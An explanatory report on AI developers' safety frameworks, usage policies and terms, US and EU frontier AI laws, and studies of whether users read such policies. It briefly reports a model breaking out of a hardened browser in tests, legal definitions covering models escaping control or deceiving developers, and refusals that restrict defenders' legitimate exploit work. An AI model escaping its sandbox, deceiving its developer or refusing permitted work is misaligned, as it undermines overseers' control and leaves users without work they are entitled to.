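# Telling users about AI developers' safety policies

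## What are these policies, and whom do they affect?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish documents about safety. Some describe how the company will check a new model for dangerous abilities, and others set rules for customers. Together, these documents largely determine what happens after someone types a request, including whether the model answers, whether anyone reviews the conversation, and whether the person keeps the account. The companies post the documents on their websites. Whether they should also tell the people affected may depend on the document and the kind of person.

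### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the company promises stronger protections for any model that has it. Nine frameworks also give conditions for calling off a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development. Twenty companies in all have signed a pledge from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 to publish such a framework. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names Mistral AI, Minimax and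 Zhipu AI among the signatories that had not yet done so. The index must be older than the count of twelve, because it has no framework from NVIDIA.

Judging by their prose, the frameworks are probably not written for customers. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk, as METR quotes it, uses the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which regulators and safety researchers will understand. A framework records what the developer intends to do and places no duty on users. The developer can rewrite it, and all twelve include a procedure for updates. Taken alone, a framework is a voluntary commitment, though laws in California and the European Union now attach legal duties to it. OpenAI has two frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework defines the company's risk levels and remains the foundation. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to match the new legal requirements.

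A usage policy sets rules on what people may use the models for, and it is plainly written for customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November, are mostly a list of forbidden uses: weapons development, fraud, promoting self-harm, political campaigning, academic dishonesty. OpenAI warns that a user who breaks the rules may lose access. A separate document, the terms of service, makes the list contractually binding.

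Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use a product. Anyone who uses ChatGPT as an individual agrees to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using it (users in Europe and Britain have a separate version). The user must then follow the usage policies and "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also apply, and they override the main contract where the two conflict.

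The contract also binds OpenAI, but to fairly little. For example, the company must give customers 30 days' notice of a subscription price rise and refund unused prepaid services if it shuts them down. A clause near the end limits the "entire agreement" to these terms and any service-specific ones, which don't include the Preparedness Framework. Customers can therefore lose their accounts for breaking the usage policy, but if they believe OpenAI has broken its safety framework, they would struggle to find a promise in the contract to sue over, though other law might help.

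The remaining document, the system card, is a developer's report on the tests and safeguards of one model. It binds neither the developer nor the user. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September and amended it on three later dates that month. The card has more than fifty figures and is written for readers who know what a privilege-escalation exploit is.

### What the usage rules contain

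Of the four policies, the usage policy is the most likely to matter to an ordinary user. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five providers' rules as they stood in November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's rules, which were the longest, then checked the other four sets against that list and added any clauses it lacked. They then sorted the clauses into fifteen categories.

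| Provider | Categories covered (of 15) | Among the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | none |
| OpenAI | 13 | critical infrastructure; sexually explicit content |
| Google | 10 | critical infrastructure; weapons |
| DeepSeek | 8 | weapons; misinformation; high-stakes uses |
| xAI | 7 | weapons; misinformation; bullying and self-harm content |

Only four categories appear in all five sets of rules: illegal activity, violence and hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform itself. The researchers took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings, so it is unsurprising that those two companies cover the most. Where a category is missing, the researchers found no specific rule, but a general ban on illegal activity may still cover the case. Google covers ten categories, but with only a few clauses in each.

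The more useful finding is that the rules can be hard to find or apply. Google had no policy specifically for Gemini, its main model. It had a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, terms for the Gemini programming interface and wider terms for all Google programming interfaces, and users had to work out which applied. DeepSeek loosely defined a minor by the age of 18 or the minimum age required in the user's country, while Anthropic used 18 everywhere. OpenAI barred national security work "without our review and approval", but the researchers found no direct link for requesting a review.

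Some rules also seemed inconsistent with the companies' own products. OpenAI's service terms disclaimed any use in diagnosis or treatment, yet the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Anthropic classed healthcare as a high-risk use that needs human oversight, and announced Claude for Healthcare the same month. These policies and products are not strictly contradictory, since a company can sell a health product and still disclaim diagnosis, but a patient who read about both could reasonably be confused.

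Davidson and colleagues conclude that users now "need to become legal experts". That goes a little beyond their evidence, because they read documents but did not interview users, and they list interviews with affected researchers as future work. They do show that several academics, reading closely and with a professional interest in the answer, could not always tell what a provider allowed. The texts have also changed since then. OpenAI now lists the factors it weighs before granting an exception, such as the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards.

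### Publication, direct notice and understanding

Publication means placing a document where anyone who looks for it can read it. Direct notice means sending or showing information to the person it concerns, for example by email, in the product or by post. OpenAI uses both for changes to its consumer terms. It promises 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that "materially adversely" affect users. All other changes take effect as soon as OpenAI posts them.

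OpenAI keeps a public changelog for its usage policies, and it summarised the November 2026 changes on a help page, *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026). People can also fill in a form to receive updates. The form falls between this kind of publication and direct notice, because any updates sent this way reach only people who already knew about the policy and cared enough to sign up. Direct notice can also concern a single decision, such as suspending an account or replying with a different model than the one the user chose (rerouting).

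Neither publishing information nor sending it to users directly guarantees that they understand it, meaning that they can tell what it implies for their own case. Suppose OpenAI emailed every user the line in its usage policy against "malicious or abusive cyber activity". A student who wants to attack her own test server, to learn how such attacks work, would still not know whether the line covers her. A developer can check its own records to verify that it posted a page or sent an email, but it has to ask users to find out whether they understood.

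### Who the affected people are

These policies affect anyone whose access, privacy or safety depends on them. Account holders are the most obvious group. They have a contract with the developer, which can reach them by email or on screen. However, many people hold accounts through work. Under OpenAI's terms, an account opened with an employer's email address may move into the employer's business account, where an administrator can read its content and restrict access. When GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI let enterprise administrators choose whether to switch it on (*GPT-6 Astra*). An employee may therefore find a feature missing because of a decision by the employer, the developer or both.

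Other people use the product of a deployer, an organisation that builds on another company's model and offers the product to its own users. A bank with a customer-service chatbot is one example. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which incorporate its usage policies, are an agreement with the business customer, in this case the bank, and allow it to offer its application to "End Users". OpenAI undertakes in its services agreement of June 2025 to email the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but the bank decides what to tell its own users.

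The developer's policy can still affect people who use its model through a deployer's application. OpenAI's Astra system card describes how deployers can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one end user without cutting off the whole application. This is fairer to the application's other users, but it also means that a company can restrict people who have never knowingly dealt with it, under rules they may never have seen.

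These policies also affect people who have no account. In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok, xAI's model, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. Davidson and colleagues, citing Wired, report at least 20,000 images from 25 December to early January. The people in the photographs may never have accepted xAI's terms or heard of Grok. xAI's rules covered child safety, but the researchers found nothing specific on sexual images of adults made without their consent. A clear notice of the rules to every Grok user would have reached the people making the images, but it would not have told the people pictured how to complain or get an image removed.

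Policies also affect non-users in less dramatic ways. A landlord or employer may use a model to help make a decision about a tenant or job applicant. OpenAI requires human review before anyone automates such high-stakes actions. The Anthropic terms that Davidson and colleagues examined required human oversight and adequate disclosure to the people affected. Under those terms, the business using the model had to inform people who might not have an account themselves. Non-users can also be affected by reports to the authorities. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material and related conduct to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and a conversation about abuse can concern someone other than the account holder.

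Safety frameworks matter most to this last group. The harms these frameworks cover are epidemics and attacks on infrastructure, and most of the victims would be people who had never used the product and whose contact details the developer doesn't have.

### From framework to refusal: GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it was placing Astra at that level, the first of its models to reach it.

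A model meets the cyber threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reports that result in the system card but not in the announcement of 1 September.

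The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at High, the level below. For a model at Critical, it also requires them during development, according to the text METR quotes. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained the model to refuse more, and added software that monitors for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model. It began the release on 3 September. The public version will review code for security holes and patch them, but it refuses more advanced work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which is a working demonstration that an attacker could use a given flaw. Defenders routinely write these to decide what to fix first.

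The refusals restrict verified defenders much less than other users. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks in OpenAI's tests with its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for verified defenders. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 5% and 90%. Sol is below the Critical level and already refused nearly all the same work, so that level cannot fully explain the refusals.

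Suppose a programmer asks Astra for a proof-of-concept exploit against her own software, is refused, and wants to know why. The terms of use send her to the usage policies, which ban compromising "another's system". That ban doesn't cover her own software, and the policies don't mention Astra or a Critical level. The Preparedness Framework defines the level and sets out the general duty to have safeguards. OpenAI's launch post states most plainly that the model will refuse her request. *Path to Astra* has a short section for users, which warns that the checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary she might reasonably read instead of the full card, mentions neither proof-of-concept exploits nor Daybreak.

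She needs the safeguards section of the system card. It covers the attacks OpenAI fears, the layers of refusal and monitoring, and how a defender can apply for wider access. This is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI withholds details that could help attackers. The card also describes a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, but she can't tell from it whether her account is one of them. Under that setting, the model refuses most of the borderline security work it would normally allow.

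## Does the law require developers to tell users, or only to publish?

The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for the most powerful AI models require a large developer to publish its safety framework on its website and report serious incidents to state officials. The developer doesn't have to send the framework to its users or tell them individually when it changes. A European code of practice requires slightly more for users, because developers who sign it must tell them how to report a serious incident.

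Other laws, such as those on consumer protection, contracts or product liability, may also give users rights to be told things. The three state laws leave any such rights in place. But the state laws deal with safety frameworks directly, so they are the first place to look for a duty to tell people about a framework.

### Which developers and risks the laws cover

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53 applies to any company that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a general-purpose model. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

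New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the original rules with text very close to California's. The codified law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

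Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, another law firm's summary. But the act doesn't require developers to publish a framework until 1 January 2028.

All three states limit the framework to "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Bad medical advice, a sexual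 image made from a woman's photograph, and the loss of an account for reasons the customer doesn't understand all fall well outside this definition. The laws therefore barely address most of the policies that an ordinary user is likely to encounter.

The European rules apply to more models and cover more risks than the American ones. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how a developer can comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's safety requirements begin at 10^25 training calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

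### What developers must publish

A framework under SB 53 must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what protections it then applies, when it uses outside evaluators, and how it prevents the theft of unreleased models. The developer must also explain how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally. New York's law lists the same topics but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one.

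The developer must then follow its framework, which is a large change for documents that began as voluntary promises. Kodama and Chen call the commitments legally binding because a developer that breaks them can be fined. But the developer still writes them. The states prescribe the topics and let the company decide how much risk is acceptable, which may encourage companies to promise less, or more vaguely.

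The laws also require a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses, any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains all this. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, to make the developer's claims easier to verify.

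Of everything these laws require, the item on restrictions comes closest to covering a usage policy, but it is fairly limited. Developers must report when they release a model, and none of the three laws requires them to publish a new report if they tighten their usage policy between releases. The phrase "generally applicable" also probably excludes restrictions on a particular account. OpenAI could satisfy this part of SB 53 by describing Astra's stricter setting for higher-risk accounts in general terms, without telling any user that it applies to them.

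Illinois also requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed the publication and framework rules. This requirement starts in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must describe and explain any material failures to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. Users in 2028 may therefore be able to read an outsider's view of whether a developer kept its promises, if they look for it.

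### Redactions and revisions

The three states have almost identical rules on what a developer can leave out. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and it must keep the removed text for five years.

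In California and New York, the developer initially decides which redactions are necessary, and readers can't easily check that decision. In Illinois, the auditor is entitled to see the unredacted versions. This should make it harder for a developer to hide an embarrassing result by claiming it is confidential, though the published audit report can also contain redactions.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the three laws defines a material modification, although New York's regulators could define the term under their general power to make rules.

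SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework first and publish the change up to 30 days later. A user could therefore spend most of a month relying on a published commitment that the developer has already dropped. OpenAI's consumer terms, by contrast, promise users 30 days' warning before a materially adverse change takes effect. SB 53's requirement to give reasons for a change is more demanding than anything in those terms, but the developer publishes the reasons on a website, where users have to find them.

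Some important decisions don't count as revisions. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cyber abilities, it applied its framework without changing the text, so the 30-day rule would not have required it to publish anything about the decision. OpenAI would have had to disclose the decision in its transparency report, which must summarise the risk assessments and their results, but not until the day of release.

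### Whom developers must tell directly

SB 53 does require direct notice to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which include deaths or injuries from a loss of control and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. The law protects these employees when they report dangers and violations to the authorities, and the developer must give them "clear notice" of their rights. The developer can either keep a notice on display in every workplace and send an equivalent to new and remote staff, or write to each employee every year and make sure that each one has received and acknowledged the notice.

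Illinois has the same rule. The same statutes require companies to tell safety staff about these rights, by a workplace notice or an annual letter, but for users they require only publication on a website. Legislators may have had a good reason, because an employee who doesn't know that the law protects her may stay silent about a danger, whereas it is less obvious what a customer would do with a 30-page framework. A developer also has far fewer safety staff than users. Still, the rule for staff shows that a duty of direct notice can be written precisely enough to enforce.

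For serious incidents, the laws require developers to report to the government rather than publish. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours to report to their own agencies. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give developers 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. None of these laws requires the developer to warn the people in danger. The authority may well warn them, and would often be better placed to do so, but it can decide whether to.

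The public will learn about incidents mainly from annual reports, in which the agencies combine and anonymise the information. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois' from January 2029. The incident reports themselves are exempt from public records laws. California's legislators justified this exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive for a theft still under investigation, but weaker for an old incident, where secrecy may mainly stop victims from learning what the developer knew.

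SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for members of the public to report incidents, but it doesn't require developers to tell their users about it. Under the European Code, Kodama and Chen write, signatories must help users and deployers report incidents by informing them of the available channels. This duty is narrow, since a user could be told about the channels without learning anything about the framework.

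| Rules | Start date | Whom the developer must tell directly | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force by January 2026 | safety staff, about whistleblowing rights | state Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | nobody individually | state Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 (framework and audit from 2028) | safety staff, about whistleblowing rights | state Attorney General |
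| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | users and deployers, about channels for reporting incidents; workers, about whistleblower policy | European Commission, from August 2026 |

### What a user can do about a violation

A user who thinks a developer has broken its framework can't sue under these laws. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and both laws state expressly that they give individuals no right to sue. Employees have more power than users here too. In California, a safety employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an urgent order against the company, and recover reasonable legal fees if she wins.

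Public enforcement could still help users. The fines apply to a developer that fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it follows the framework. Developers can defend a false statement by showing that it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. A single $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so publicity and repeated violations may worry it more.

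Other laws might give a user a claim of her own. If a model injures her, she might bring a failure-to-warn claim, arguing that the developer knew of the danger and failed to warn her. The developer might reply that it had described the danger in a system card on its website. But all three state laws provide that their duties add to those under other laws and do not replace them. Publishing the card as SB 53 requires would therefore not, by itself, release the developer from a duty to warn her if another law imposes one. That other law would determine whether the card was an adequate warning. New York also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

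The state laws don't address terms of service either. A company may post new terms and treat anyone who keeps using the product as having accepted them. Contract and consumer law determine whether those terms bind the user, even if the company has complied with a frontier AI law.

Regulators could extend the existing duties to some degree. New York's law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The law gives information after a critical safety incident as one example, but its wording doesn't clearly cover a duty to notify individual users. Cities have less power to add duties. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A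 city council that wanted residents notified of a developer's framework would probably have to persuade its state legislature.

### Would a duty to explain produce good explanations?

A legislature could go further and require developers to explain their policies to users in plain language. SB 53 requires "a short and plain statement" of a safety incident, but that statement goes to state officials. Developers must publish their frameworks for the public "clearly and conspicuously", which seems to mean easy to find, and the law sets no standard for how easy they must be to read.

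An experiment suggests that rules requiring plain-language explanations would be hard to make work. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) studied 194 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning. Most had worked or done research as data scientists, and about half as software engineers. The researchers asked them to write explanations for an imaginary device that screens diabetics for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device grades the disease from 0 to 4 using images of the eye and the patient's age and gender.

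Each student had to make web pages with a general account of the device, such as a handbook for nurses, and an explanation of one diagnosis, such as a handout for the patient. The task took about eight hours. Beforehand, the students had lectures, readings and a lab session on explaining models, but no training in medical communication.

In the first semester, the researchers randomly divided 124 students into six groups, each with a different version of a policy. Half of the versions contained only a sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* calling for plain-language documentation. The other half added a detailed list of what the documentation had to cover, including the model's limitations, the personal data it used, and how to report harm. Some versions gave the purpose as helping people work with the AI, some as preserving their dignity, and some gave no purpose.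 The students had to assess their own compliance, but it didn't affect their grades.

The wording made very little difference. Students in every group tended to report the model's accuracy, although only those given the long versions were asked to. They rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although all of them were asked to in the opening sentence. The long list made them only slightly more likely to mention the model's limitations, and the stated purpose had no detectable effect. Students seem to have written about what they already understood, and many then said they had followed the instructions when they clearly had not.

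The next semester, 70 students received the detailed policy, and this time their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but only 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm, and only 20% stated what personal data the device had used. Some students encouraged patients to report problems without giving them anyone to contact.

The comparison between the two semesters is weaker than the comparison between the six wordings, because the graded students came from a later class. They also received clearer instructions on whom to write for, which may have helped. However, the later class did no better than the earlier one at naming the responsible organisation, a requirement the researchers happened to have dropped. This supports their conclusion that grading caused the improvement.

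Grading probably mattered more than wording because it gave students a reason to address items on the list that they would otherwise have skipped. It did much less to improve the writing. The policy asked for text at an eighth-grade reading level, which an American 13-year-old should be able to read. Only four explanations of a diagnosis passed an automated test of reading level, and no student passed on both parts of the task. Over both semesters, the researchers judged that 88% of the solutions would probably make no sense to anyone without expertise in machine learning. One student gave the patient an array of numbers showing how much each pixel in the top row of the image had influenced the result.

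Enforcement clearly reduced only one of the four common faults the researchers identified, which was ignoring how people would use the device. The rubric required students to think about harms and how to report them, which drew their attention away from the model, but it didn't make them write more simply. One student objected that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation."

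Good explanations were possible in the time available. One student told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described how it could affect their sight, and advised them to see an eye specialist urgently. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, drawing on interviews with patients and medical staff, but no patients or nurses took part in the assessment. The researchers acknowledge that they may be harsher critics than ordinary users.

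A large AI developer can hire professional writers and lawyers, so it should do better than students working alone for eight hours. The students also judged their own compliance poorly, and that finding may apply more readily to developers. It supports outside checks like the audit in Illinois, but an auditor who goes through the statute's requirements will mostly learn whether the documents are complete. Nahar and colleagues recommend that policymakers suggest specific methods, such as interviewing users and running experiments to see whether an explanation works. For a safety policy, that could mean showing a draft notice to a sample of users and asking them what the model will refuse to do, who can read their conversations, and how to appeal.

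## How many users read such documents, and do shorter notices help?

Very few people read the contracts and policies they agree to online. In studies, simpler or more prominent versions have mostly had little or no effect. Nearly all of this evidence is about software licences and privacy policies, which resemble an AI developer's terms of service much more than its safety framework. Researchers know less about chatbot users, and the most detailed study interviewed only 21 people.

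### What people do

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, measured reading by tracking online shoppers instead of asking them about it. Their data came from a panel of American households that had agreed to install software recording every web page they visited and how long they stayed there. The researchers studied visits in January 2007 to the websites of 66 companies that sold software online or gave it away. Each site included the company's licence, the contract that sets out what a customer may do with the software, but customers could buy or download the software without opening the licence.

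Some visitors to a software company's website only want a manual or help with a fault, so the researchers counted shoppers in several ways. The loosest count includes any visit to at least two pages, and the strictest includes only people who started to pay.

| Visits counted | Number | Licence opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers, 2 or more pages | 120,545 | 55 | 0.05% |
| Retailers, 5 or more pages | 67,769 | 50 | 0.07% |
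| Free software, 2 or more pages | 28,007 | 40 | 0.14% |
| Free software, 5 or more pages | 13,520 | 30 | 0.22% |
| Retailers, 5 or more pages, combining a person's visits over the month | 40,697 | 49 | 0.12% |
| Retailers, person started to pay, combining visits over the month | 3,534 | 6 | 0.17% |

Anyone who spent at least one second on the licence page counted as a reader. Even with this generous definition, no group had many more than two readers per thousand. The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers 90 companies and has the same main result.

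Most people who opened a licence can't have read much of it. On retailers' websites, they typically spent 29 seconds on it. The average licence had 2,277 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so 29 seconds is enough for about a twentieth of it. Shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or gave its software away. This is fairly sensible if people save their attention for companies they have less reason to trust.

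The researchers wanted to test an argument that lawyers and economists often make against regulating contracts. According to this argument, a company may treat all its customers well even if only some of them read the contract. The company can't tell who reads it, so if enough readers would refuse to buy on bad terms, it has to offer everyone good ones.

Offering good terms pays off for a company only if enough customers read them. Suppose a product sells for a price *p*, better terms would cost the company an extra *c* per copy, and a share *r* of customers read the terms and don't buy if they are bad. Ignoring other costs, the company earns *p − c* per customer if it offers good terms and (1 − *r*)*p* if it offers bad ones. The first amount is at least as large as the second only if *r* is at least *c/p*. Using the prices of maintenance and support contracts, Bakos and colleagues estimated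 that good terms might cost about 20% of the product's price. A fifth of shoppers would then have to read the licence, around 200 times as many as did.

The 20% is a rough estimate, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If good terms cost only 2% of the price, the company would still need about 20 times as many readers. Companies might offer decent terms for other reasons, such as protecting their reputation, but the study didn't test those.

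Shoppers could also learn about a licence from someone else who had read it. The researchers checked for this by looking at visits to 25 popular websites with product reviews, consumer complaints or technology news. Across 148,552 shopping visits, they found only three shoppers who opened a page about licence terms on those sites, and one was looking at a mock licence.

This is strong evidence about what people did, but it is nearly 20 years old. The researchers also left out companies that made customers click "I agree" beside the licence, because they wanted to study people who could choose whether to open it. New users of online services often have to agree to the terms before they can start, and they might pay more attention when the terms are in front of them.

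In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested something closer to that situation by asking 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants were undergraduates in a large communication class in the eastern United States, according to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*. They believed that their university was working with NameDrop and that they were helping to evaluate the site before its launch.

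The sign-up page let the students skip the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option, and 74% of them did. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would take 29 to 32 minutes to read at 250 to 280 words per minute. All the students then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, about a twentieth of the 15 to 17 minutes that a full reading would have taken.

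The researchers had hidden alarming clauses in the terms. NameDrop could share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and users had to hand over their first-born child as payment. In a consumer law blog post about the study, Jeff Sovern quotes part of the clause about children, which remained enforceable until 2050 for users who had none yet. Of the participants, 98% missed these clauses and 93% agreed to the terms.

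Since 7% refused the terms and only 2% noticed the clauses, most of those who refused must have had some other reason. They spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms than the people who agreed. Reading may have put them off, or they may have read more because they were already suspicious.

NameDrop probably isn't a fair test of how carefully people read when a lot is at stake. The students had reason to trust the site because their university seemed to endorse it, and they may not have planned to use it much. But people also sign up for real services because their friends, employer or university suggested it, so the experiment is fairly close to how people ordinarily sign up.

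### What people say they do

People say in surveys that they read much more than this. Pew Research Center (2019), an American polling organisation, found that 9% of adults said they always read a company's privacy policy before agreeing to it, 13% said they often did, 38% sometimes and 36% never.

Pew also asked how much of the policy people read. Among people who read policies at all, 22% claimed to read them all the way through, according to National Law Review (2020). About 60% of adults said they read policies at least sometimes, so those who claimed to finish them were around 13% of all adults. Dark Reading's *Americans Fed Up with Lack of Data Privacy* (2019) mistakenly reported the 22% as a share of all Americans. Even 13% may be too high, since Lee Rainie, who directed the research, told Dark Reading that Pew doesn't check people's answers and called the 22% "a high-water mark".

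For the later survey in *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), Pew Research Center reversed the question and asked 5,101 adults how often they clicked "agree" without reading. Of these, 56% said they did so always, almost always or often, 22% said sometimes, and 18% said rarely or never.

Taken literally, the last figure implies that nearly a fifth of Americans usually read privacy policies, about a hundred times the share of shoppers who opened a software licence. Exaggeration probably explains some of this difference. Bakos and colleagues suspected that surveys greatly overstate reading because people feel pressured when asked about it. People may also count skimming as reading. A NameDrop student who scrolled through the privacy policy for 73 seconds might honestly say that she had read it.

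The wording of the question also seems to affect the answers. Bakos and colleagues describe one survey of 92 law students in which only 4% of those who shopped online said they read standard contracts "as a general matter". In another, of 147 students in law and other subjects, 60% said they skimmed or read parts of a contract before agreeing to it. The two groups may have behaved in much the same way.

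But the surveys and the browsing records measure different things. Pew asked people about their habits, while Bakos and colleagues counted individual visits, so somebody who reads one policy in 50 could truthfully answer "sometimes" and still not show up as a reader in a month of browsing records. People may also care more about privacy policies than about software licences. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a research review by the Behavioural Insights Team, found no field study of how often consumers open privacy policies that was comparable to the one on licences. The gap between the surveys and the browsing records therefore doesn't show that people exaggerate their reading a hundredfold.

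Surveys suggest that understanding what companies do with their data does not make people read more. Pew Research Center's *A deep dive into online privacy choices* reports that Americans who know more about privacy and feel confident with technology are especially likely to skip privacy policies frequently. The Behavioural Insights Team also cites a small survey of 144 computer security professionals in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Fewer than 11% in each region said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited.

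These people may have learned from experience that reading a policy rarely helps them. A customer can't negotiate the terms and has to accept them to get the product. In Pew's 2023 survey, 61% of adults thought privacy policies were ineffective at explaining how companies use people's data, and 69% saw them as something to get past. If people skip the policies because reading them rarely helps, a campaign to teach the public about privacy probably wouldn't produce many more readers.

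### What chatbot users do

Chatbot users may have better reasons to read than people buying software in 2007. Many of them use the product every day, and some tell it about their health, their work or their legal problems. In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans about how they chose AI tools and what they tried to find out about them. The researchers recruited participants from August to October 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They advertised the study as being about people's experiences with AI tools and didn't mention security or privacy, so that participants would feel less pressure to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

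Fifteen of the 21 said they had consulted a company's official documents about security or privacy. Thirteen had skimmed them and the other two had used an AI tool to summarise them, so it seems nobody had read one closely from beginning to end. One of these two complained that the privacy statements were 50 or 60 pages long. Six participants had looked at articles or online communities such as Reddit, a higher share than among the software shoppers, though these were people's recollections rather than browsing records.

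Skimming left some people unsure of what they had agreed to. Six participants attributed this to long or difficult language. Others found the documents reassuring without taking in the details. One woman who had skimmed the terms for ChatGPT and Gemini said she hadn't understood everything and had quickly got bored, but the privacy policy still made her feel "a little bit better".

That reassurance could be misplaced. In an older Pew survey of about 1,000 internet users, 52% wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential, according to Research Live's *Half of Americans ‘don't know what a privacy policy is’*. A company can state in its privacy policy that it shares the information with others. A user who sees that a policy exists but doesn't read it may therefore feel safer than someone who never looked, without having any more reason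 to.

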